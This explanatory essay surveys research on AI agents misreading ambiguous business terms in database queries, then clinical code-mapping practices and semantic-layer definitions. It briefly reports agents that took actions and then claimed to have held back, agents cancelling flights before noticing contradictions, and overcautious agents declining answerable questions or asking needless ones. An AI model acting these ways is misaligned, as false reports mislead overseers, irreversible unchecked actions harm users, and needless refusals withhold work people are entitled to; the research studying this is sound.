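Suppose a manager asks an agent for last month's revenue. The company counts revenue after refunds, but nobody has given the agent that rule.

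1. The agent searches the database for something that resembles "revenue". No column has that name, but the orders table has one called `amount`, which is a plausible match.
2. The agent writes a query that adds up `amount` for every order in the month. The database checks that the column exists and holds numbers. It can't check whether `amount` is what the manager meant.
3. The query runs and returns £1.20 million. Revenue is usually a little over a million, so the number looks normal. The correct figure, £1.10 million, would have looked just as normal.
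4. The agent replies that revenue was £1.20 million. The manager doesn't read the query and has no reason to doubt the answer.

Adding "before refunds" to the reply would have given the manager a chance to object.

Automatic checks at the third step catch only some of these errors. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) describes an agent that checks each result for problems such as impossible values or the wrong time period before returning it. During development, 14 of the 86 answers that passed these checks were still wrong.

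Even when an agent finds the right columns, it may have to choose how to combine them. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) studied four models that turn requests into SQL, the standard language for database queries. One request was for the "average rental price per day" of films. If two films each cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six, the average of their daily prices is ($3 + $1) / 2 = $2, but the average price divided by the average rental period is $6 / 4 = $1.50. All four models averaged the daily prices. Two mentioned the choice, and only one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also supplied the second calculation.

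In *AgentOnto*, Pan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent semantic error" for a query that runs but returns a result with the wrong business meaning. They gave 606 requests about economic development and air quality to four existing systems, all running on a GPT-5.6 model. About a quarter of the requests either needed a clarifying question or couldn't be answered from the data. The systems still returned results for 92% or more of all requests, and between 44% and 56.5% of those results were wrong. These errors include ordinary mistakes in writing queries, so the error rates don't measure the effect of ambiguity alone. But because the systems answered nearly every request, getting an answer doesn't indicate that the request was clear or answerable.

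### Recognising an ambiguous question and asking about it

An agent that doesn't ask about an ambiguous term might not have noticed the ambiguity, or might have noticed it and answered anyway. Su and Cardie tried to tell these cases apart in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), using 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of which human annotators had labelled ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

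Su and Cardie tested ten models, most from 2024 or earlier. In one setting, they asked each model to answer the question, and another model checked whether the response included a clarifying question. In the other, they asked the same models to judge whether the question was ambiguous. They ran both settings with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. The table gives results for five of the models. The first three columns of figures are for runs without the passages.

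| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Same, with Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

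GPT-4.1 judged three-quarters of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, but when asked to answer them, it requested clarification only about three times in a thousand. Adding the passages made eight of the ten models ask less often and none ask more often. Su and Cardie think the models took the passages as a sign that the question was answerable. Agents typically retrieve documents or table descriptions before they answer, so if they react in the same way, retrieval could make them less likely to ask for clarification.

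The evidence that the models recognised ambiguity is weaker than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4.1 also called half of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished clear questions from ambiguous ones. The models rarely asked for clarification partly because Su and Cardie had told them to answer. A wrong answer about who played Annie also does little harm, so a model may reasonably guess.

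Xu and colleagues tested newer models on database requests. They wrote 204 sets of three requests that differed in one choice about how to calculate a figure. Two requests each specified a different method, and the third left the choice open. They told the models to state any assumption that the request didn't settle and to provide queries for other interpretations.

The four models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the older Claude Haiku 4.5. They mentioned the open choice in 38% to 70% of the sets, depending on the model. Even when a model had shown that it could calculate both versions, it returned both for the open request only 15% to 58% of the time. These models disclosed the choice much more often than those in Su and Cardie's experiment, but they had explicit instructions to do so and still often left it out.

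When a model missed one of the two versions, it could usually calculate that version if the request specified it (72% to 94% of cases, depending on the model). Xu and colleagues conclude that the models fail at reporting rather than computing. That is a fair reading, but being able to calculate a version on request doesn't show that the model had already thought of it.

In *ABISS*, Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026) found that models often miss ambiguity. The ten models they tested, nine open-source models and Claude Haiku 5.5, classed about half of the ambiguous database questions as answerable, such as "List recent courses", which doesn't specify how recent. On one of the two datasets, accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 53.7% to 64.6% when the researchers told the models what kind of problem each question had.

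When a model asked for clarification and got a relevant reply, the accuracy of its queries was on average within 3 percentage points of what it achieved when given the intended meaning from the start. Most of the loss in accuracy came from questions where the models never asked.

Xu and colleagues report that commercial products handle open choices differently from models used on their own. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects a question that its classifier marks as ambiguous. Databricks' Genie asks a clarifying question when the customer has instructed it to, and Microsoft's Fabric data agent also depends on the customer's instructions. When these products answer, they choose one interpretation and state it. The user can then see the assumption, but still has to read the statement and realise that another interpretation was possible.

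### Agents that can send, delete and pay

An agent with access to email or a bank account may do something that nobody can undo, whereas a wrong number can be corrected later. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in 42 simulated environments with tools for jobs such as sending messages, managing files and booking travel. They wrote 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. In the other, a single change gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask.

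One of the eight kinds of change makes the instruction ambiguous. "Clean up my Gmail", for instance, could mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists. The tasks come in pairs, and an agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't score above 25%.

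Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly matched it. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they shouldn't. They did worse on ambiguous instructions than on most of the other kinds of change, passing an average of 39% of pairs, calculated from the published scores. GLM-5 did best on these, with 53.3%, while GPT-5.5 scored 33.3%. Each kind of change had only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each task once, so small differences between models mean little.

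In tasks where they should have abstained, the agents refused or asked about as often when the task involved an action such as sending or deleting (63%) as when it only called for a report (62%). In about 3% of all runs of these tasks, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

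Across generations, Claude and Gemini models got better at abstaining, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at it but better at completing tasks.

### Missing information and competing meanings

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks, which can take dozens or hundreds of steps. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks that models could already at least partly complete, and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated user questions. They ran trials to see whether each removal made the agent fail, and built a set of 285 altered tasks. They state that they tested underspecification, not competing meanings. Their agents had to notice missing information, such as which file to use, whereas "inactive customer" can be read in several ways even though no words are missing.

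The table shows results for 100 altered tasks that required agents to use various software tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The last column comes from a separate set of 100 altered coding tasks. Pu and colleagues give no figures for Opus on that set.

| Model | Solved without the option to ask | Solved with it | Runs in which it asked | Coding runs in which it asked |
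|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 63% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 73% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0% |

With the full instructions, the models solved between 87% and 100% of the original tasks, so asking recovered much of the loss but not all of it. How often Sonnet asked also varied with the kind of work, from nearly three-quarters of its runs with software tools to only about a tenth of its coding runs.

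Pu and colleagues also compared ways of removing information. They suggest that a vague phrase such as "the file" can mislead an agent more than leaving the information out entirely, because the phrase gives the agent something to attach a confident guess to. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues, whose models handled an average of 51% of the pairs with a missing detail and 39% of those with an ambiguous instruction.

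In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous. The difference was 12.5 percentage points for the goal of a task and about 34 for its constraints. This does not contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, who measured whether the agent stopped rather than whether it completed the task correctly. An agent choosing between two meanings will sometimes choose the right one, but it will seldom guess a missing budget correctly. Ambiguity may therefore cause fewer failures per request but be harder for the agent to notice.

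### Do agents ask too much?

Some agents ask for clarification. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in almost every run with software tools, but it gained less from each question than any other model tested with tools. Among the runs where a model asked any questions, a judge model found unnecessary ones in 38% for GPT-5.2, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Still, on the coding tasks, the option to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%.

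The instructions greatly affected how often an agent asked questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one version that the user was waiting to help, and in another that the user was a busy executive. Over 300 runs each, it asked 266 questions in the first version and 124 in the second. The gain in its score for partial progress fell from 25.6 percentage points to 16.7. The software that supplies a model's tools and instructions also matters. In *AM-Bench*, the rate of asking varied about twice as much between these software packages as between models.

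An agent can ask needless questions and still miss the ones that matter. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that agents writing database queries tend to stop asking questions too early, and that forcing them to ask more made their queries more accurate. But when they had to ask ten questions per request, only about five concerned a real ambiguity. Roughly three were unimportant, and the user couldn't answer another two.

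Lee's agent, which follows fixed rules about when to answer, ask or decline, was too cautious in a different way. In a test of 80 tasks, it declined 12 questions it could have answered and asked for clarification unnecessarily 4 times. A larger model without these rules answered all 16 ambiguous questions without asking for clarification. The test illustrates the trade-off but is weak evidence of its size, because it used invented company data and older models, and one person wrote the tasks, the rules and the scoring.

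Newer models seem able to avoid needless questions. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, they almost never raised a choice that the wording had already settled. Su and Cardie's older models, by contrast, would have asked about a great many clear questions if told to ask whenever they judged a question ambiguous. A good test therefore has to count both needless questions and failures to ask when necessary. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that another benchmark, HiL-Bench, penalises agents for both.

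### Scoring the interpretation separately from the query

The usual test for a system that writes database queries compares its result with that of a reference query. If the question has two valid readings, the test accepts only the one used in the reference. Xu and colleagues examined BIRD, a widely used benchmark, and found that about one in ten of its development questions has a second reading that changes the answer. For 79 questions where both readings were valid, accepting either raised the four models' accuracy from 25% to 57%, because the original scoring had marked answers wrong when they used the other valid reading.

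Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, propose a different method in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*. Their method separately assesses whether the agent understood the question, whether it used the right data and calculations, how well it reasoned about the results, and how well it wrote the answer. For each question, a specialist in that part of the business writes down what a good answer requires, such as the official data table, dates, filters and steps of the analysis. The evaluators then check the agent's recorded queries against these requirements.

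They tried the method on an internal agent, with 50 business questions, two model configurations and three runs of each question. One finance question asked how first-quarter revenue compared with the year before. In one run, the agent's totals were within about 0.3% of the expected ones, but it had used the wrong table and left out a required breakdown into the number of projects and the revenue per project. In the stronger configuration's 30 finance runs, the agent didn't use the official table in 15 and skipped the breakdown in 27, although every final answer looked complete and plausible. Using the wrong table is closer to a silent assumption, because the choice of table can determine what "revenue" counts, while skipping the breakdown is a fault in the analysis rather than a misunderstood term.

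Most worryingly, the stronger configuration changed its tables or its interpretation between repeated runs on 41 of the 50 questions. Only one question got a stable answer. A change of table doesn't always make an answer wrong, because two tables can hold the same figures. But a manager who asks the same question on Monday and Thursday could get figures based on two different definitions and conclude that the business had changed. In the workshop, the nine readings of one article came from nine teams, but these different readings of the same question came from a single agent.

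The weaker configuration changed its tables or interpretation on fewer questions (21), but it gave up early in 73% of its runs. The study covers one company and two unnamed models, and only the ten finance questions had complete written requirements.

### Planted gaps, simulated users and real incidents

Most of these experiments rely on gaps that researchers created on purpose, so they can't show how often ordinary requests are ambiguous. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, half the tasks required the agent to hold back. If one request in fifty at a company is ambiguous, and an agent mishandles 40% of those, ambiguity will lead it to mishandle 0.8% of all requests. Real requests also come with a history, such as last month's report, that may make the meaning clear without the agent having to ask.

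Some of the planted ambiguities may not be real either. Two experts checked a sample of the questions by Sullutrone and colleagues and found both readings natural in 84.3% of the ambiguous cases. Lee relabelled 50 tasks after a delay, without looking at the original labels, and matched them on only 11 of the 15 ambiguous tasks. An agent that simply answers such a question may be making a sensible judgement. The ambiguous questions in BIRD, however, were not planted, and each was meant to have one correct answer.

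Simulated users probably make asking look more useful than it is. In the experiments by Pu and colleagues, the simulated user is a language model that has the complete original task and can answer any question about the missing parts. A real manager may be unavailable, or may never have decided what "inactive" means. This weakens the evidence on how much accuracy agents recover by asking. It matters less for the evidence on whether they ask, because an agent decides that before it gets any reply.

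Liu and colleagues also had no human results for comparison, so the experiments show that agents are unreliable with ambiguous instructions, but not that they are worse than the employees who would otherwise do the work. In the workshop, every team was confident and none matched the reference cohort, which suggests that people also choose an interpretation without saying so.

All of this evidence comes from tests, and none of it includes an accident at a real company traced to an agent misreading a business term. The cancelled flights were simulated, and Kolli and colleagues don't report any decision based on a wrong answer. The closest real case in these studies involves human researchers rather than an agent. Xu and colleagues describe an influential economic study that linked high public debt to slow growth. The study averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries,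 so a country with a single high-debt year counted as much as one with many. With corrected data and equal weight for every year, average growth in high-debt countries was 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%.

A similar mistake by an agent, such as leaving refunds out of a revenue figure, could easily go unnoticed because it wouldn't trigger a warning. The wrong drug identifiers at the Department of Veterans Affairs were discovered after two and a half years because a clinician saw a plainly false warning.

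## Which practices reduced errors in clinical maps?

A wrong but valid code sets off no warning, so people who build clinical maps try to prevent errors or mark the entries they are unsure of. Researchers have measured the effect of a few of these practices. Hripcsak and colleagues' hand-built concept sets selected almost exactly the right patients. Stroganov and colleagues lost less meaning by translating directly than by going through another coding system. Social scientists who had a study's computer code reproduced its results far more often than those who had only a description. Most other practices are supported only by the judgement of the people who adopted them.

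The National Library of Medicine's map from SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM uses several of those practices. A doctor records a diagnosis in SNOMED CT, and the map suggests billing codes for it. According to the library's *SNOMED CT United States Edition*, the September 2026 release maps more than 142,000 concepts. The library recommends that a clinician or professional coder review the suggested codes, and doesn't intend the map for fully automatic coding.

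### Two mappers who work separately

Two specialists map each concept independently. If their entries are identical, the result is final. If the entries differ, a third specialist reviews them, and the team discusses the hardest cases. Fung and Xu describe in *Synergism between the Mapping Projects* how the library took this method from an earlier international project that mapped SNOMED CT to ICD-10.

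Some made-up numbers show why double mapping should help. Suppose each mapper gets 10% of concepts wrong, their mistakes are unrelated, and two mappers who are both wrong choose the same wrong code half the time. Both are then wrong on 1% of concepts, and on 0.5% they choose the same wrong code, which goes into the map without further review. With a single mapper, 10% of the codes in the map would be wrong. The two mappers disagree on 18.5% of concepts, which go to the third specialist, who will also make some mistakes.

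Real mistakes are probably not so independent, because both mappers have the same training and search the same index. If a term misleads both in the same way, they will agree, and nobody will look at the entry again.

Fung and Xu think double mapping is necessary for consistent and reproducible maps, but they don't compare it with single mapping. Double mapping also takes a lot of time. A trained mapper needs about 10 minutes per concept, so mapping 20,000 concepts twice takes about 6,700 hours, not counting the time spent resolving disagreements.

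To save time, the team sometimes uses an existing map from another organisation in place of one of the two mappers. If the outside map matches the specialist's entry, the entry is final. If not, the team ignores the outside map and a second specialist maps the concept. Where a reliable outside map existed, the average number of new maps per concept fell from 2 to 1.3. A wrong outside map does little harm because it will seldom match the specialist's entry.

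Fung and Xu also compared the library's map with the international one, which gives some idea of how much disagreement remains after double mapping. They used a program to convert 4,317 entries of the ICD-10 map into ICD-10-CM, and 976 of the results (23%) differed from the library's published entries. They reviewed a random 100 of these. In 63, ICD-10-CM had a more specific code that ICD-10 lacked, and in 29, the two projects had interpreted a term differently.

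Neither ICD index, for example, lists allodynia, which is pain from something that doesn't normally hurt. The ICD-10 project filed it under "Other and unspecified disturbances of skin sensation", and the library filed it under "Hyperesthesia", which means heightened sensitivity.

If the sample is typical, the two projects interpreted between 6% and 7% of the 4,317 concepts differently, although both used double mapping. The figure might have been higher if the projects had been fully independent, but the library had used converted entries from the unfinished ICD-10 map as one of its outside maps, which would have made the two maps more alike.

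### Rules that depend on the patient

One SNOMED CT concept may need different billing codes for different patients. For such concepts, the map has an ordered list of rules, and software uses the code beside the first rule that is true of the patient. If a diagnosis may need two codes, the map has two lists, and each supplies at most one code.

Fung and Xu show the early version of the map for omphalitis, an infection of the navel. ICD-10-CM has one code for newborns and another for everyone else, and requires an additional code if the record names the bacterium.

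| List | Rule | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Main code | If the patient is at least 29 days old | L08.82 Omphalitis not of newborn |
| Main code | Otherwise | P38.9 Omphalitis of newborn without hemorrhage |
| Additional code | If the record has "staphylococcal omphalitis of newborn" | B95.8 Unspecified staphylococcus as the cause |
| Additional code | If the record has "streptococcal omphalitis of newborn" | B95.5 Unspecified streptococcus as the cause |
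| Additional code | Otherwise | none |

Two invented patients show how the rules work. Grace is ten days old, and her record describes the infection as staphylococcal. The age rule is false for her, so the software moves on to "otherwise" and takes P38.9. In the list for the additional code, the staphylococcal rule is true, so it adds B95.8. Femi is 40 years old, and his record lists only "omphalitis". The age rule is true for him, so the software takes L08.82 without going on to "otherwise". Neither bacterial rule applies, so he gets no additional code.

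The order matters because "otherwise" is always true. If it came before the age rule, the software would stop there and code Femi as a newborn.

"Otherwise" also applies when the record lacks a fact that a rule needs. If Femi's age were missing, software that simply followed the list would give him the newborn code, just as it would if the record showed he was under 29 days old. This should be rare, because hospital records nearly always include a patient's age, but it shows how a default can add false information to a record when a fact is missing.

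The National Library of Medicine deliberately left out a default code for some concepts in its map. ICD-10-CM has a code for female infertility and another for male infertility, but none that covers both. The map therefore assigns "Unexplained infertility" to N97.9 if the patient is female and N46.9 if the patient is male. If the record doesn't specify either, the map gives no code.

The rules also need exact definitions of words that people use loosely. Unless the official coding sources give ages, mappers must treat "neonatal" as under 29 days, "infant" as under 1 year, "juvenile" as 1 year to under 18, and "senile" as 65 and over. Some of these boundaries are debatable, but they keep mappers from writing different rules for the same word.

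According to the specification, the library set a limit because writing a rule for every exception would be impractical. If a concept has ten or fewer descendants, mappers check whether each one needs a different code. If it has more than ten, they usually supply only a default code and a warning that they have not checked all the descendants. Even so, the National Library of Medicine's *SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM Release Notes* (2024) count 270,434 map records, with as many as 44 in a single list.

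The rules also rest on judgement, in that the specification reports no trial comparing maps with and without them. But some hardly need a trial. For example, ICD-10-CM reserves P38.9 for newborns, so a map that gave that code to everyone with omphalitis would be wrong for every adult with the condition.

### Written advice and unfinished codes

Sometimes the map can't test for a detail because SNOMED CT concepts seldom contain it. For example, many ICD-10-CM codes specify which side of the body a disease affects. An outer ear infection has separate codes for the right ear, the left ear, both ears and an unspecified ear. If the SNOMED CT concept doesn't specify a side, the map gives the code for an unspecified ear, H60.90, with the advice "consider laterality specification". The code is usable and adds nothing false, and the advice prompts someone with the patient's notes to choose a more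 specific one.

Injury codes need a different approach because ICD-10-CM has no "unspecified" option for their last character. For a broken bone, that character shows whether the visit is the patient's first for the injury, a follow-up, or treatment for a lasting effect. The map therefore gives a fracture of the shaft of the ulna, a bone in the forearm, the code S52.209?, with a question mark in place of the missing character. Nobody can bill with that code until someone replaces the question mark. If the mappers had assumed a first visit, they would often have been right, but a wrong code would have looked the same as a correct one.

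Other mappings rely on an assumption. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the US agency that maintains ICD-10-CM, tells mappers to treat diabetes of unspecified type as type 2. "Overdose of antidepressant drug" maps by default to accidental poisoning, even though the source concept doesn't mention intent. In both cases, the target is narrower than the source concept because it adds a detail that the doctor may not have recorded.

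These assumptions make coding consistent, but they can mislead someone who doesn't know about them. A researcher who counts suicide attempts from billing codes could miss overdoses that the map classed as accidental because nobody recorded the intent. When a default comes from the agency, the map can include the note "mapped with NCHS guidance", so a coder can see its source. But the note is in the map, not the billing code, so the researcher is unlikely to see it.

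### Concepts left without a target

Mappers must use only a concept's formal name and its defining links. They may not add what a doctor probably meant. Stroganov and colleagues' curators did this when they assumed that patients with rubella had no complications. If the name and the links conflict, mappers give the concept no target until someone clarifies it.

Each map record has a status code. Most records are coded "properly classified", or "context dependent" if the target depends on facts about the patient. The other codes indicate why a record has no target.

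| Status | Why there is no target | Who can resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Source concept is ambiguous | The concept's name and defining links conflict | The editors of SNOMED CT, with the head of the mapping team |
| Mapping guidance is ambiguous | ICD-10-CM's instructions are unclear | The National Center for Health Statistics |
| Cannot be classified with available data | A necessary fact is missing, or ICD-10-CM doesn't cover the concept | Someone who knows the fact, or nobody |
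| Retired from map scope | The map's editors withdrew the concept | Nobody needs to |

While an ambiguous concept waits, the mappers record what they have learned about it in a notes field. After the editors settle its meaning, the mappers finish the entry and change its status. SNOMED International's *Evaluation of Source Meaning* describes the same procedure for the international map to ICD-10, except that questions about ICD-10 go to the World Health Organization.

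Mappers can complete some entries despite a confusing name. SNOMED CT lists "Multiple duodenal erosions" as a synonym of "Hemorrhagic duodenitis", a bleeding inflammation of the first part of the small intestine. The synonym looks wrong because erosions suggest an ulcer. But the formal name and the links agree with each other, so the mappers complete the entry and report the synonym to the editors.

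"Cannot be classified with available data" is less helpful than the other status codes because it covers very different situations. For unexplained infertility, it means the software needs the patient's sex. For a normal finding or a diagnosis that a doctor has only suspected, it means the concept is outside the scope of ICD-10-CM, and no question to the doctor would produce a code. In a list for additional codes, it can mean the patient doesn't need one, as for Femi. A program can't determine from the status alone whether to ask for more information. It also has to check the written advice, which for infertility includes the note that the map depends on sex.

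In the September 2024 release, 10,277 of 134,654 concepts (7.6%) had no target because of ambiguity or because they were out of scope. The release notes don't separate the two reasons, so the figure doesn't measure how often medical terms are ambiguous.

The library also relied on judgement when it adopted the status codes. Their main advantage is that they keep unresolved guesses out of a map that thousands of people use. They also record why a gap exists, which OMOP's concept 0 does not. The disadvantage is that hospitals get no suggestion for an ambiguous concept until the editors have decided what it means.

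### A provisional code, followed by questions

The library also wrote a demonstration program, I-MAGIC (Interactive Map-Assisted Generation of ICD Codes), to show how a hospital's record system could apply the rules while a doctor is still at the keyboard. When the doctor enters the patient's diagnoses, the program immediately gives whatever codes it can. It then prompts for missing facts, applies the rules again with the answers, and repeats this until no prompts remain.

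The National Library of Medicine's *I-MAGIC Implementation Guide* (2013) describes a procedure in which a program checks rules in order and finds each one true, false or undecided. If the record lacks the patient's age, for example, a rule about age is undecided, so the program saves a question about it and moves to the next rule. When it reaches a true rule, it selects that rule's code and skips the rules below, because they can no longer affect the result. It then asks only about the undecided rules above the one it used and any details that the written advice says to consider.

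For chorioamnionitis, an infection of the membranes around a fetus, the program immediately gives the user O41.1290, a valid code that leaves the details unspecified. It then offers questions about the trimester and, if there is more than one fetus, which one is affected.

If the program already has a valid code, the user decides whether to look at the questions. The guide calls this "optional refinement". If the program has no code, or only one that ends in a question mark, it shows the questions automatically, which the guide calls "mandatory refinement". A herniated bladder, for instance, has no code until the user enters the patient's sex.

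This is a clear rule for when to ask, but it depends on whether the code is valid, not whether it is right. If Femi's age were missing, the program would offer the newborn code P38.9 and record a question about his age. Since P38.9 is valid, the question would be optional, and a busy doctor could skip it.

The designers also tried to avoid unnecessary questions. The map for toxic encephalopathy, brain damage from a poison, lists nine more specific conditions that could change the code. The program combines them into one menu because "users might resent nine yes-or-no questions," according to the guide. It also checks the patient's other diagnoses for answers. If the record rules out a broad condition, the program rules out every narrower form of it too.

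An answer taken from another diagnosis could be out of date or irrelevant, so the program marks every code that such an answer changed. It finds these codes by running the map with and without the other diagnoses and comparing the results. The doctor can then see which codes depend on the program's inferences and check those first.

The guide explains how the questions work but includes no test of whether doctors answer them or whether the final codes are more accurate.

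### An experiment on map-assisted coding

Fung, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested the map in a randomised experiment, reported in *Using SNOMED CT-encoded problems to improve ICD-10-CM coding*. They randomly assigned doctors' de-identified notes from outpatient visits to usual or map-assisted coding. Professional coders did the work in both groups. With map assistance, coders also saw the codes that the map suggested for the patient's problem list, the list of diagnoses that the doctor keeps up to date.

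The coders agreed on a correct set of codes for each note through a Delphi process, in which experts give their opinions over several rounds until they reach a consensus. The researchers then measured each coder's accuracy against this set, using precision, recall and the F-score that combines them.

Reliability was measured as the overlap between the codes that two coders entered for the same note using the same method. This overlap was calculated as it was for the workshop cohorts. If one coder enters codes A, B and C and another enters B, C and D, they share two of four codes, so the overlap is 50%.

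| Outcome | Effect of map assistance |
|---|---|
| Time per note | 1.5 minutes less on average (p = 0.006) |
| Reliability | small increase, not statistically significant |
| Accuracy | small increase, not statistically significant |

The map made coders faster, and a time saving that large would be unlikely if the map had no effect on speed. Accuracy and consistency also rose slightly, which could reflect a real improvement that the experiment was too small to confirm, or could be due to chance. The experiment therefore did not establish that the map reduced errors or made coders more consistent, but there was no sign that it made the codes worse.

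More experienced coders benefited more. Perhaps they could tell more quickly which suggestions to accept. If so, a hospital that gave the map to inexperienced staff instead of training them would benefit less.

Fung and colleagues also examined the cases where the map did not find the correct code. Errors in the map caused only 12% of these failures. Most happened before the map was used, because the doctor had left a diagnosis off the problem list, which a second mapper can't correct, or because the hospital had matched its own term to a poor SNOMED CT concept.

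The experiment compared coding with the map and coding without it. It can't show how much double mapping, the rules and the written advice each contributed, because the map included all three.

### Recording the type of match

A map can also include a label for how well each target fits. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, has a map format called ConceptMap that labels each pair of codes this way. In FHIR's fourth release, the labels include "equivalent", "wider", "narrower" and "inexact". "Inexact" can apply to codes that overlap but each cover something the other doesn't. If a target is narrower or inexact, the map's author has to add a comment, which for a narrower target should explain how it is narrower.

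Labels like "wider" are easy to reverse because people have to remember which of the two codes the label describes. Stroganov and colleagues made this mistake for tardive dyskinesia. FHIR Release 5 replaced "wider" with "source-is-narrower-than-target", which is clumsy but hard to misread.

The Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM) records mappings in a plain table. Each row has a source, a target and a label such as `exactMatch`, `broadMatch` or `narrowMatch`. It also gives the method behind the match, such as manual review or a program's comparison of names. A reader can then treat a broader match that a specialist chose differently from one that a program produced by comparing names.

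Labels let software handle each type of match differently. A research database might accept exact and broader matches automatically but send narrower ones to a person, since a narrower code may add facts that nobody recorded. *SnomedProceduresToIchiInexact* (2026), a draft map from SNOMED CT to the World Health Organization's classification of health interventions, puts its inexact matches in a separate file and states that nobody has clinically reviewed them. A label can still be wrong, because it records the judgment of the map's author.

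Each label describes only one pair of codes, so even a correct label may not reveal a problem that matters to a particular study. To find out whether a target code mixes patients who belong in the study with patients who don't, a researcher has to look up every source code that maps to it. The case for labels so far rests on this kind of reasoning rather than on a trial comparing labelled and unlabelled maps.

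The library's map to ICD-10-CM has a field for the relationship between source and target, but the specification advises against calling the two equivalent in most cases, because the systems differ in detail and purpose. The library relies more on rules and written advice, which suits a coder choosing a code for one patient. A researcher with millions of records can't read advice for each one and would probably find a relationship label more useful.

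OMOP now has labels for the type of match, but they are easy to miss. In *Concept relationship metadata and the community contribution spreadsheet*, a post on OHDSI's forum, Blau describes a separate file in the February 2025 vocabulary release with a column for these labels. People who contribute new mappings fill in a corresponding column with `exactMatch`, `broadMatch` or `narrowMatch`. They can also give a justification, though the released file did not include a column for it.

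The labels are not in OMOP's patient tables or its main table of relationships, which lists both exact and broader matches as "Maps to". A researcher who queries for everyone with "Peck by bird" won't see that some of them had a goose bite unless they look up the original codes or the separate file.

### Keeping the source code beside the target

OMOP has a more thorough safeguard, which is to keep the original code in the record. According to InterHop, a French association that promotes open-source software for health data, a record holds three versions of a code. For a patient with type 2 diabetes, these would be the code the hospital entered (E11.9), OMOP's number for that ICD-10 code, and the number of the standard concept it maps to.

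A researcher can undo a merge by querying the original codes. For example, a query on the source field can include 314.0, which the definition of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder included, and leave out 314.00, which maps to the same target. This eliminates the error that merging the two codes made unavoidable. No experiment is needed to establish this, because the source field still distinguishes the two codes.

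Source codes can't restore details they never contained, such as the word "paroxysmal", which was missing from the 2012 patient's billing record. A query on source codes also needs a separate list for every coding system in the data, which is work a common vocabulary is supposed to save. It therefore makes sense to run most of a query on standard concepts and use source codes only for targets that mix wanted and unwanted patients. Hripcsak and colleagues' definitions had few such targets.

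The source field is even more useful when a code has no standard concept to map to. Vanderbilt HIPLab's *update cdm_source documentation*, a copy of OMOP's instructions, says that a drug with no standard equivalent gets concept 0 but keeps its original code, so someone can map the record again if the vocabulary later adds the drug. The instructions also use concept 0 when the record gives only a class of drug, so the mapping doesn't require a guess about which drug in the class the patient took.

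Keeping the source code also lets researchers measure errors. Hripcsak and colleagues could count the patients who were wrongly included or missed only because their database still held the original codes. If the hospital had overwritten those codes, the translated cohorts would have looked just as plausible, but nobody could have checked them.

Hospitals that use the library's map can keep the SNOMED CT diagnosis in the patient's record and generate the ICD-10-CM code from it when they send a bill. Fung and Xu call this "code once, use multiple times". The hospital can then return to the more detailed diagnosis later. Researchers who work with insurance claims may not have the SNOMED CT code, because an insurer that receives only the bill has only the billing code.

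## Do written business definitions make agents more accurate?

Researchers who doubt a translated medical code can often check the original, but a business term such as "revenue" may have no written definition, so an agent has to guess what it means. Agents generally gave more correct answers when researchers supplied written definitions, and in some tests the improvement was large. But they still got many questions wrong, and a written definition can be wrong or out of date.

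### What a usable definition contains

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) describes a semantic layer as largely a record of decisions that an experienced analyst would otherwise make from memory, such as whether "sales" means online sales or sales through every channel. A usable definition of "inactive customer" for the online shop might look like this:

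| Part | What the shop writes down |
|---|---|
| Formula | No order and no login in the past 180 days. An automatic delivery counts as an order. |
| Source tables | `orders` and `logins`, not the newsletter's mailing list |
| Unit of counting | One person, even if that person has several accounts |
| Required filters | Leave out staff and test accounts |
| Dates | Count back from the end of yesterday, UK time |
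| Loose terms | "Lapsed" and "dormant" mean the same as "inactive" |
| Owner | Head of marketing |
| Version | 2, in force since 1 September 2026. Version 1 used 365 days. |

Of the shop's four customers, this definition selects only Dev, because Ana logged in yesterday, Ben had a delivery last week, and Chloe logged in three weeks ago. The last two rows of the table show who can settle a dispute about the definition and which rule an older report used, but they don't affect today's query.

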